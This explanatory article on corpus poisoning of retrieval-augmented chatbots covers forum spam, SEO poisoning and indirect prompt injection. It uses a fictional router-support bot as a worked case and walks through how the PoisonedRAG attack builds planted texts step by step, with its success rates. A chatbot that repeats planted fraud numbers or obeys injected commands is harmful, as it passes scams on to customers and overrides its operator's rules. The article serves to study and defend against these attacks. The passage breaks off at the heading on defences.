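# SEO and forum-spam poisoning of retrieval-augmented generation

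## How a chatbot answers from retrieved web text, and how web text is manipulated

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up texts for each question and a language model writes its answer from them. RAG dates from 2020 and has become a standard way to give a chatbot material missing from its training, such as a company's manuals, today's news, or a forum thread about a recent fault. It reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them, and it lets the chatbot link to its sources. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot and chooses those sources. The corpus is the collection of texts the system can search, which may be a stored copy or the live web.

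Outsiders can add text to many of the corpora that chatbots search. The retriever, the component that picks texts for a question, looks for similarity, so it returns any document close to the question "whether or not that document is actually true" (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *TriShieldRAG*). In corpus poisoning, an attacker exploits this by publishing texts where the system will find them, so that it gives the answers the attacker wants. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the attacker doesn't need to touch the model or the user's prompt. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 42 describe attacks that act mainly on the corpus before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers describe defences that act mainly at that stage.

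### From web page to answer

A RAG system with a stored corpus prepares that corpus before anyone asks a question. A crawler, a program that fetches pages one after another, copies the chosen sites. Other software then cuts each copy into passages small enough to look up separately and show to the model. Short passages match narrow questions well but lose the surrounding text, while long ones keep that text but include unrelated material. Losing the surrounding text can be serious on a forum, where a cut may separate a bad reply from a later one that warns against it.

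Next, an encoder (usually a separate model from the one that writes the answer) turns each passage into an embedding, a list of typically hundreds of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about the same thing get similar lists. The encoder also turns the user's question into an embedding, and the retriever compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows, multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both arrows' lengths. With toy embeddings of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while the same question and a passage at (4, −3) score 0. The score does not depend on whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

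The retriever keeps the k best-scoring passages, the top-k. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the whole procedure in two lines:

$$R(q, \mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}\right)$$

$$y = F(q, R(q, \mathcal{D}), P)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\mathcal{D}$ the corpus with its documents $D_i$, $E$ the encoder, $\sigma$ the similarity measure, $P$ the instruction prompt, $F$ the language model and $y$ the answer. In the second line, the model receives the question, the instructions and only the top-k passages from the corpus. Real systems often add a keyword search, or a second model that re-sorts the best candidates, but they still cut off the list of candidates at some point.

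Suppose a customer asks a router maker's chatbot why the router's light turned red after the update. The corpus is the maker's help pages and public forum, and k = 3. The scores are invented.

| Passage | Score | Rank before the attack | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted forum reply with a false support number | 0.88 | absent | 1 |
| Forum reply from a user with the same red light | 0.84 | 1 | 2 |
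| Forum reply from a user whose restart helped for a day | 0.81 | 2 | 3 |
| Official help page with the correct fix | 0.78 | 3 | 4 |
| Official warranty terms | 0.42 | 4 | 5 |

Before the attack, the model receives the correct fix along with two customers' stories, and it can answer well. After the attack, the official page and its score are unchanged, but the page now ranks fourth, so the model never receives it. The page was vulnerable because it used the terms "status LED" and "firmware", which is not how customers talk. The attacker wrote the planted reply to match the customer's likely wording.

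To be retrieved, the planted reply only had to beat the third-best score, 0.78, not the top score of 0.84. In a data void, where little reliable text exists on a question, the score to beat could be much lower.

Exposure happens when the retriever returns a planted text and the text reaches the model. The attack requires exposure, but exposure alone is not sufficient. The model must also base its answer on the planted reply rather than the two honest ones, and with k = 4 it would have the official page too. The end result is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of target questions that get the answer the attacker wanted.

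### Stored index or live search

The router maker's chatbot searches a stored index of pages from sites its operator picked. A planted text has to be on one of those sites when the crawler visits, and after that it competes only with the other passages in the index. If a moderator deletes the planted reply an hour after the crawl, the copy stays in the index until the operator refreshes it.

Other chatbots search the live web for each question, so the attacker's main obstacle is the search engine's ranking. Google (2026) announced a guide for website owners in May 2026 that covers its AI answers. According to the guide, Google's core ranking systems retrieve pages from the ordinary Search index, and the AI features then use the information on those pages and link to them. A page is eligible only if it is in the index and could appear in normal results with a snippet. The attacker can therefore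 publish anywhere, including on their own site, but the page has to outrank much of the web and get past Google's spam filters.

During live search, the model often sends out several related queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model might search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. An attacker's page that doesn't rank for the user's own question could still enter the answer through one of these narrower queries, where there is less competition. Google, however, treats pages mass-produced for such variations as spam if their main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

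Some systems fall between the two, such as a chatbot that queries a forum through the forum's own search box. Attackers can also manipulate a site's internal search rankings. MITRE's *Stage Capabilities* (2022), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, notes that attackers may do this on developer platforms such as GitHub, which can rank results by signals like popularity.

### Search spam before and after chatbots

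Search engine optimization (SEO) is the practice of making pages more visible in search results. Most of it is legitimate, such as writing clear titles, keeping links working, and answering what people ask. Search spam is the dishonest part, and it is nearly as old as web search. Spammers have tended to fake whatever signals search engines rely on, and the engines have tended to be slow to respond. In May 1996 Eric Convey of the *Boston Herald* described "spamdexing", in which site owners loaded pages with hundreds of irrelevant terms so that search engines would list them. Google, which started in 1998, also counted links from other pages as a sign of quality, so spammers built link farms, groups of sites that exist to link to one another. In 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its results for using doorway pages, which are made for search engines rather than visitors. Its Panda and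 Penguin updates of 2011 and 2012 targeted thin content and fake links.

SEO poisoning is the criminal use of these techniques. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Search engine optimization poisoning* describes attackers who push malicious sites above legitimate ones to spread malware, steal personal data, or get people to call a false helpline number. The DFIR Report's *BengalSEO Part 1* describes a campaign, identified in March 2026, that used lure pages to bring searchers to malware and tech-support scams. It attributes the campaign to an operation in Rajasthan, India, driven mainly by two IT service companies and their owners.

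The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells users to look for warning signs such as misspelled addresses, odd fonts and cluttered design. This is sensible advice for someone looking at the page. But someone who gets the same phone number from a chatbot sees it in tidy prose, and would have to open the source page, if the chatbot links to it, to see those signs.

Anyone with a forum account can manipulate web text by posting spam. Forum spam is part of a broader problem with user-generated content (UGC), the text that the public can add to a site, such as forum replies, reviews and wiki edits. Google lists spammy forum posts, blog comments and uploaded files in its spam policies, and notes that site owners are often unaware of them. For years, spammers posted comments for the links, which gave ranking credit to other sites. Google therefore proposed the "nofollow" tag, which a forum can add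 to a link so that it carries no credit. The tag does nothing against corpus poisoning, because the attacker wants the words of the reply in the model's prompt and may not need a link.

Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This is reasonable for most sites, but it also gives a stranger's thread on a respected forum a better start than the same text would have on a new domain.

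Generative engine optimization (GEO), the newest of these practices, means writing or placing content so that AI answers cite or recommend it. Pranjal Aggarwal and co-authors introduced the name in a 2023 paper. It covers honest work, such as a shop rewriting a muddled product page, as well as dishonest work, such as a shop paying for fake praise in forum threads. Google argues that ordinary SEO still applies because its AI features rest on its ordinary ranking, and that "inauthentic mentions" around the web help less than people think. It offers no figures for this, and it has an obvious interest in discouraging people from trying. Gizmodo's *Google's spam policies now apply to attempts to manipulate AI* reports that the company's definition of spam now includes efforts to manipulate generative AI responses as well as rankings.

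### Advice to the user and commands to the model

Planted text can contain two kinds of malicious instructions. The first is harmful advice meant for the user, such as to call a fraudulent number or install malware. The second is an injected command meant for the model, such as to ignore the operator's rules or pass on private data. Security researchers call the use of injected commands indirect prompt injection.

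Injected commands succeed because current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data in a prompt, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. If a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to approve it, the tool may comply. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with queries that keep data and commands apart. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a clean fix, and advises designers to limit what the system can do with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgment.

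Harmful advice requires no such confusion. A model that finds a support number in a forum reply and gives it to a customer who asked for one has done what its operator built it to do. Restricting what the system can do doesn't help much either. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) examines a system that diagnoses faults in computer clusters by consulting runbooks, which are pages of repair steps. The system can only give advice, but a corrupted runbook can still cause damage because an engineer working in the middle of the night may run the destructive command it recommends.

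Detecting prompt injection does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning, as Xu and colleagues point out. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small detector to read the user's question together with the retrieved text and flag text meant to redirect the model. On held-out examples from the synthetic dataset used for training, it caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts. It detected almost none of the texts from PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack that plants false answers written in fluent prose. The detector looks for instructions that don't fit the user's question, so it tends to miss false statements that answer the question directly.

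A filter that flags every instruction would be unsuitable for customer support, where the good passages consist of instructions. Prompt-Guard-86M, a small classifier from Meta and one of the rival detectors Rai tested, caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless texts, because it reacted to ordinary instructional writing. Defending against harmful advice requires checking whether a claim is true and whether its author is in a position to make it, and often neither can be judged from the wording of a passage. A single planted text may carry both kinds of instruction, so an operator needs defences against both.

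### Poisoned corpus or poisoned model

Training-data poisoning differs from corpus poisoning, although both can begin with the same web page. In the notation of Tran and colleagues, corpus poisoning changes $\mathcal{D}$ but not the encoder $E$ or the model $F$, whereas training-data poisoning changes $E$ or $F$. Their survey describes TrojanRAG, which trains a compromised retriever to fetch the attacker's texts whenever a trigger appears in the question, and BALD, which fine-tunes the language model so that a trigger in the retrieved text causes unsafe behaviour.

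An operator who finds a planted text in the retrieval corpus can delete it, and once every copy is gone it no longer affects new answers. Deleting a web page doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, so the model has to be retrained or replaced. An attacker who plants text in the corpus gets results as soon as a crawler or search engine picks up the page, whereas one who targets training data has to wait for the next training run and can hardly predict what effect one page will have among billions.

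Google notes that its models use crawlable public content both to learn patterns and to ground particular answers, so the same page can serve both purposes. When a chatbot gives a false answer, a rough way to tell whether it came from training or from retrieved text is to switch retrieval off and ask again. If the false answer persists, deleting texts from the retrieval corpus will not fix it.

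## A support bot that reads a public forum

Halden, a fictional maker of home routers, runs the support bot from the red-light example. The bot's corpus combines help articles, which Halden's staff write and check, with a public forum, where anyone with an email address can open an account and post. Halden included the forum because customers describe a new fault there within hours of a bad update, in much the same words that other customers will use when they ask the bot. The official article may take a week. A crawler copies the articles and threads into one index, and the bot answers on Halden's website under Halden's logo.

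An update has left many routers showing a red light, and users are posting about it in a forum thread. The attacker adds a polite, on-topic reply, about as long as the others, claiming to have fixed the same fault by installing a "repair tool" or calling a support line. The tool is malware, or fraudsters run the support line. The reply contains harmful advice but no injected command.

Someone reading the thread can see that the person giving the advice joined yesterday and that the next person disagrees, but the bot presents the advice to customers as Halden's answer, without those details.

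### What the attacker can and cannot do

Halden's attacker has the same access as any customer. They can open accounts, post and edit replies, and read everything on the public site, including the official articles they are competing with. They can also ask the bot about the red light from time to time to find out whether the planted reply has affected its answers. If the bot links to its sources, the attacker also learns which passages are ranking above the planted one.

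The attacker cannot change the model, the retriever, the index, Halden's instructions to the bot or the official articles. They have no moderator or employee account and never see similarity scores. Someone with that access would have broken into Halden's systems, and Halden would need ordinary computer security rather than anything specific to RAG.

The attacker earns money from the calls or installations, so they want as many customers as possible to act on the harmful advice. An absurd answer shared as a screenshot would embarrass Halden but earn the attacker nothing, and it would probably lead a moderator to the reply.

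### Five steps from post to victim

The attack succeeds only if five things happen in order. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step | What it mostly depends on | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post stays up until the crawler visits | Moderators and users' reports | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The crawler adds it to the index | Which pages the crawler covers | 0.8 | 0.4 |
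| The retriever returns it for a customer's question | The customer's wording and the competing passages | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| The bot repeats the advice in its answer | The model and the other passages in the top-k | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| The customer follows the advice | Trust, and how badly they need the internet back | 0.1 | 0.006 |

Suppose that 10,000 customers ask about the red light during the period when the planted reply would be in the index. The expected number of victims is

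$$10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 60$$

Sixty is a correct average, but Halden will almost never see 60 victims. The multiplication would describe a typical outcome if each customer faced all five steps separately, with a fresh coin toss for whether the moderators had missed the post. In that case the total would nearly always fall between 45 and 75. But there is one post and one index, so the first two steps succeed or fail once for everybody. With probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 the reply gets into the index, and then the expected number of victims is

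$$10{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 150$$

With probability 0.6 it never gets in, and the bot misleads nobody. Otherwise the bot misleads about 150 people, so the expected number of victims is 0.4 × 150 = 60.

The third step is partly shared too. A retriever normally returns the same passages when the question and the index are the same, so the 0.3 is better read as the share of customers whose wording retrieves the planted reply. If Halden put a button on its site that sent the bot one fixed question about the red light, everyone who clicked it would get the same passages. If 0.3 is the chance that this question retrieves the reply, Halden would face a 12% chance of about 500 victims and an 88% chance of none, which still averages 60.

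This affects which defences are worth having. Halden could halve the expected harm by halving either the first chance (say, by hiring more moderators) or the fourth (with a more sceptical model). Better moderation would leave a 20% chance of 150 victims, while a more sceptical model would leave a 40% chance of 75. The averages are equal, but a company that could survive 75 angry customers and not 150 might reasonably prefer the more sceptical model.

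An attacker who targets several companies can profit reliably from a method that usually fails against any one of them. If they try the same attack on the forums of ten router makers, with the same invented probabilities and independent outcomes, the expected number of victims is 600. The chance that the reply enters none of the ten indexes is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

One benefit of sharing is that Halden's own staff can see the problem. Once the reply is in the index, 15% of customers (0.3 × 0.5) receive the harmful advice. An employee who asks the bot about the red light once would probably miss it. An employee who tried 20 wordings, each with an independent 15% chance of producing the advice, would have about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Removing the copy from the index then protects every later customer.

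The attack success rate in a laboratory study typically corresponds to this 15%. Researchers usually plant the text in the corpus themselves and check the answer automatically, which leaves out the moderators, the crawler and the customer's decision. A reported rate of 90% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of attempts on a real forum would work. Some of the missing steps can be measured, and researchers have measured exposure for edited forum threads in an attack called WARP. The customer's decision is probably the hardest step to study, because an ethical experiment can't let people call real fraudsters.

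### Whether companies run bots like Halden's

They do, although the details vary a lot between products. The clearest case is Zendesk, which sells customer-service software. Its generative search writes a short answer above the ordinary search results in a client's help center. According to Zendesk's *How does AI generative search choose which article to pull information from*, the software evaluates the "top matching articles and community posts" and generates the answer from them, as Halden's bot does. Zendesk tells clients that the answer is "only as good as your content". It turns the feature on by default and includes up to 100,000 such searches a month in its plans, so a client with a public community may be running a bot like Halden's without having given it much thought.

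Other vendors present forum threads as an advantage. Kapa's *Answer your community's questions* recommends indexing past threads from the chat platforms Slack and Discord, or from the forum software Discourse, alongside the documentation so that old answers become searchable. Discourse (2025) describes its own assistant, Ask Discourse, which searches the company's support forum as well as its documentation. Higher Logic's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes an online community's chatbot, which uses RAG over content that members have contributed.

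Kapa's bots can also post answers in the community. If a company lets a bot both post in a forum and retrieve from it, the bot could repeat a planted claim in its own reply, and that reply could enter the index unless the operator excludes the bot's posts. In that case, deleting the attacker's original reply would still leave the bot's copy of the claim in the index.

Zendesk's AI agents, the chatbots that talk with customers, are a separate product and have been harder to connect to a forum. In a 2025 instruction, Zendesk explained that the agents do not search live data and that clients have to import what they want the agents to use. To import community posts, a client had to extract the relevant content by hand and convert it to a supported format, such as a CSV file (a plain-text table), markdown or plain text. This is tedious, but it means an employee handles the posts before they are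 indexed, and a careful employee might question a support number posted by a stranger.

Zendesk has since changed this arrangement. In November 2025, it let its Essential and older AI agents answer from external sources, including crawled web pages (Zendesk, 2025). Those agents could previously use only help-center articles. In June 2026, Zendesk announced that it would move existing customers of its Advanced agents to new infrastructure between July and the end of the year (Zendesk, 2026). After the move, clients cannot upload new CSV files themselves until Zendesk finishes a new importer. Until then, they have to ask customer support to use that route from the 2025 instruction. The restriction also covers new versions of old files, while the old content stays retrievable, so a client who found a planted reply in an earlier import could not upload a corrected file without asking support.

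The crawler is now the easier route, and no employee has to read each post. Zendesk's *Using a web crawler to index external content* explains that the crawler can start from a client's public website and follow links up to four levels deep within the same domain. If Halden's forum were a section of its main site, a crawl meant for product pages could also collect threads unless someone set a filter to exclude them. The crawler also indexes text that is in the page's source but hidden on screen, such as the contents of a folded panel, so the bot can still read an unpopular reply that the forum has collapsed but left in the page.

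Zendesk recommends the crawler for help centers and product pages and considers a weekly or monthly import enough for most organisations. The general crawler runs weekly unless the client picks another schedule, though the June 2026 announcement describes daily runs for the migrated agents. A more frequent crawl isn't necessarily safer, because it removes deleted posts sooner but also picks up new posts sooner. Suppose Halden's moderators always delete a planted reply after exactly one day, and each crawl drops whatever has disappeared from the forum. A weekly crawl has a one-in-seven chance of copying the reply before moderators delete it, and the copy then stays in the index for a week. A daily crawl is practically certain to copy it, and the copy stays for a day. On average, the reply spends one day in the index either way.

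A planted reply can stay searchable longer when a crawl fails, because Zendesk keeps the previous results. Clients can also choose to crawl only once, in which case a planted reply caught in that crawl would stay until somebody noticed it.

When a company builds a chatbot with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and adds a public website as a source, the bot looks for answers through Bing, restricted to the addresses the company has chosen. The planted reply therefore has to be in Bing's index rather than in one that Halden controls. Halden might also include its forum by accident. If it enters its bare domain, the bot also uses content from the subdomains, and many companies keep their forum on one.

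Microsoft warns builders that an agent that uses a forum or social network as its source "might generate nonsensical, irrelevant, or inappropriate answers", which raises the risk that the system will reject answers. On a trial page, Microsoft tells people not to use sites with forums or comments from end users, because these can reduce the relevancy of answers. Both warnings are about quality, so they suit a forum full of jokes and half-remembered advice, but the planted reply is relevant, clearly written and polite. Testing whether the bot gives relevant answers would therefore not show a builder whether it is vulnerable to the attack.

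According to Microsoft's *Use public websites to improve generative answers*, Copilot Studio filters harmful content, tells the model to ignore search results classified as prompt injection, and performs grounding and provenance checks. A grounding check tests whether the retrieved text supports the answer, so an answer that faithfully repeats a false support number from a forum reply should pass. In its list of common questions, Microsoft acknowledges that the system "doesn't perform an accuracy check", so users could see inaccurate information from a chosen source, and it recommends that companies choose a source they trust. Halden could follow that advice by leaving the forum out, but it would lose the early reports that made the forum worth including.

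### What a company may owe for its bot's answers

If a customer calls the number in the bot's answer and loses money, the fraudster is liable but unlikely to be found, so the customer may seek compensation from Halden. The best-known chatbot cases don't address this situation because they all concern mistakes rather than planted text, but they do show which of Halden's defenses would probably fail.

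*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

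Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and found the company "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers also rejected the idea that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, saying that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a site is more accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

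Linking to the forum thread under the bot's answer might therefore do little for Halden. But Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires more than a false statement. The company must owe the customer a duty of care and have made the statement negligently, and the customer must have reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. Of these, Halden could most easily contest negligence. A customer could point out that Halden indexed strangers' posts without reading them, and Halden could answer that it took reasonable care and that a criminal deceived it too. The tribunal had no reason to consider such an argument in Moffatt, because Air Canada's chatbot had contradicted the airline's own policy.

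Two German rulings from May 2026 go further, although neither awarded damages to a misled customer. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as medical specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and drew only on the company's web texts and FAQs, which did not contain the claim. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still treated the answers as the company's own commercial acts. The judges reasoned that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot, since it had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter after the association complained. They also rejected the argument that people know chatbots make mistakes, and thought that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer.

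The court added that, even if it had applied a duty-of-care test, Aesthetify should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications and made sure the answer was correct before launch. A router company could hardly fail to expect a question about its support number. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

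The other German case is closer to Halden's in that the bot drew on other people's web pages. Google's AI Overviews had associated two publishing companies with scams and subscription traps. The publishers said the system had confused them with unrelated firms. Google replied that it only displays third parties' information automatically, so it is liable only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. In an interim ruling, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google responsible for the generated answers and prohibited most of the statements. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcomed the decision as the accountability the public needs, and noted that the court also rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

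Halden would probably argue, as Google did, that the words came from someone else, in this case a stranger on the forum. The Munich ruling suggests that this argument may fail in Germany once the bot has turned the stranger's words into its own answer. But the publishers in that case wanted false statements about them stopped, whereas Halden's customer would want money back after a fraud, and a court might treat the fraudster's part in the loss differently.

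According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), US courts had apparently made no comparable decision by mid-June 2026. In California, AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Halden could therefore blame the attacker in California, but the customer's lawyer would presumably reply that planted posts on a public forum were foreseeable.

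## PoisonedRAG: five planted texts among millions

Once the planted reply is in Halden's index, 15% of customers receive the harmful advice, but that number is invented. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured the same stage of an attack in the laboratory. The researchers planted five texts per target question among 2,681,468 ordinary ones, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. Their attack became the standard form of corpus poisoning, and researchers still test defences against it. *GuardRAG* (2026), for example, reuses the planted texts that Zou and colleagues released.

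### What the attacker tries to maximise

The attacker chooses M target questions and a false target answer for each, then plants N texts per question. They cannot read the corpus or send questions to the chatbot, so they know less than Halden's attacker, who can do both. In the notation introduced earlier, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[F\big(q_i,\ R(q_i,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma),\ P\big)=a_i\Big]$$

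Here $\Gamma$ is the set of all planted texts, $\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma$ is the corpus after the attacker adds them, and $a_i$ is the target answer to question $q_i$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 when it is false. The sum counts the questions on which the attack works, and dividing by M gives the attack success rate. The attacker looks for the planted texts that maximize this rate. $\Gamma$ appears only inside the retrieval step $R$ because planted texts can influence the answer only through retrieval.

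The attacker can't solve this problem directly. They would need the corpus, the retriever and the model, and even with all three, a search through possible texts would be expensive. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced the problem with two simpler conditions for each planted text $T$:

$$T\in R(q,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(q,\{T\},P)=a$$

The retrieval condition (left) requires the text to appear in the top-k results for the target question. The generation condition (right) requires the model to give the target answer when this text is the only passage it sees.

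Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary. The retrieval condition is, since a text outside the top-k cannot affect the answer. The generation condition is closer to a rule of thumb. A text that produces the attacker's answer on its own may fail when retrieved alongside a genuine passage, and the attacker can test it only on a model of their own, which may differ from the chatbot's.

### One half to be found, one half to be believed

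The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is as similar to it as possible, but gives the model no false answer to repeat. A fluent passage that states the false answer may be enough to make the model repeat it, but still rank below legitimate passages.

Zou and colleagues avoid the conflict by building each text from two parts, $T = S\oplus I$, where $\oplus$ means joining them end to end. $S$ gets the text retrieved and $I$ supplies the false answer. To make $I$, the attacker has a language model write about 30 words supporting the false answer. The attacker then asks the model the target question with that passage as its only context, and generates new passages until the model gives the false answer. With GPT-4, this took between one and three tries on average.

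How the attacker makes $S$ depends on what they know about the retriever. If they know nothing (the "black-box" setting), $S$ is a copy of the target question. If they have the retriever's encoder, perhaps because the operator uses a public one, they can tune $S$ to it (the "white-box" setting):

$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \sigma\big(E(q),\,E(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

White-box attackers start from the question and keep swapping words for others that raise the similarity score. This took about 26 seconds per text in the experiments, and it can leave a string of unrelated words at the front that would look odd to a human reader. The black-box text reads like a question followed by its answer, as help pages and forum posts often do.

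### The experiments

Zou and colleagues took 100 target questions from each of three public datasets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), MS MARCO (real Bing searches) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several texts). All the questions had short factual answers, such as the release date of a phone. GPT-4 made up a wrong answer to each, and the researchers checked these answers by hand. The system retrieved five passages per question, and an attack counted as a success if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output.

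The table gives the results for the black-box setting with five planted texts per question. The default model was Google's PaLM 2, and the last column adds GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna.

| Question set | Texts in the corpus | Correct answers before the attack | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Attack success, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 88–97% |
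| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 89–96% |

The automatic scoring slightly overstated the attack's success. When the researchers read GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions themselves, they counted 92% as successes rather than 97%. In one case, the planted text set its false claim in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated the claim with that qualification and then gave the real answer, but the automatic check still counted the response as a success. The system also got 30% of the Natural Questions wrong without an attack, so some of the attack's successes were on questions it already answered incorrectly.

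Testing each half separately shows how much the split contributes. The first number in each cell is the share of the five places that the five planted texts took, and the second is the attack success rate. Both are for PaLM 2 in the black-box setting.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| False answer only | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
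| Both | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

The false answer worked just as well on HotpotQA without the question in front of it. HotpotQA questions tend to be long and name several things, so a passage that answers one presumably repeats enough of its words to rank highly. The copied question made the most difference on the two sets of real searches, which are closer to what people type into a support bot.

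Knowing the retriever gave the attacker little advantage. On Natural Questions, planted texts took all five places instead of 96% of them, but the success rate stayed at 97%. On HotpotQA, success fell from 99% to 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps slightly damage the meaning of the text, and that a clean copy of the question helps the model as well as the retriever. Keeping the choice of retriever secret therefore gives an operator little protection.

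The scoring formula matters more when the attacker knows the retriever. Zou and colleagues mostly used the dot product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the arrows' lengths. An attacker can therefore raise a text's dot-product score by making its arrow longer, which has no effect on cosine similarity. Switching to cosine similarity on MS MARCO lowered white-box success from 90% to 83% and slightly raised black-box success. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran the attack with the original code in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and also found the dot product more vulnerable, particularly in the white-box setting.

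A much larger corpus gave almost no protection. Zou and colleagues built a chatbot on a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, cut into 21,015,324 passages, and asked it the same questions. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker didn't know the retriever and 97% when the attacker did. The corpus was nearly eight times as large, but extra passages only help if they outscore a planted text on the target question, and few passages about other subjects do.

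An operator who checks the chatbot on a general sample of questions would probably not notice the attack. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted. In the black-box setting, the system retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

PoisonedRAG also tested the attack on more elaborate systems. Self-RAG and CRAG assess retrieved passages before relying on them, yet the black-box attack still succeeded on 77% and 78% of Natural Questions, respectively. The planted texts are relevant to the question, so a relevance check tends to let them through. An agent that chose its own searches resisted somewhat better, with the attack succeeding on 72% of Natural Questions, 58% of HotpotQA and 52% of MS MARCO.

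### Why five texts can fill the whole context

When k = 5, five planted texts can fill every retrieval slot. On Natural Questions they filled 96% of the slots, or 4.8 out of five on average, so for most target questions the model received five planted passages that agreed with one another. A careful reader given only those passages would probably have made the same mistake.

Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that a test like this doesn't show whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence, because the attacker's texts dominate the context. Korn's own experiments use one planted text among ten retrieved passages. The objection is fair if the 97% is meant to measure the model's judgement, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the attack, since someone who can open one forum account can usually open five.

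Zou and colleagues measured how the attack's success rate changes when planted and genuine passages are mixed. They fixed the number of planted texts among the five passages, again using PaLM 2 and the black-box texts.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
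| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text is only one of the five passages in the context but succeeds 48% of the time, probably because most of the other passages don't answer the question. Zhang and colleagues checked the five passages retrieved for Natural Questions without an attack, and for most questions only one supported the correct answer. The planted text therefore usually competes with one relevant passage, and choosing between the two at random would give about the same success rate.

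Zhang and colleagues then added five correct texts to the corpus for each target question. Each text began with the question itself, which gave it the same retrieval advantage as the planted texts. Attack success on Natural Questions fell from 62% in their rerun to 11%, and to 3% with 30 added texts. On MS MARCO it fell from 81% to 30% and then to 8%. Some of the drop came from fewer planted texts being retrieved. But with five added texts, the retrieval score for planted texts only halved, from 0.96 to 0.48, while attack success on Natural Questions fell by more than four-fifths, so having correct passages to compare must also have helped the model.

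The attack's success rate depends on how the number of planted texts compares with k, the number of texts retrieved. Each additional planted text raises the success rate until there are k of them, after which adding more has almost no effect. If the operator raises k above the number of planted texts, legitimate texts fill the remaining places and the success rate falls.

### The defences that Zou and colleagues tried

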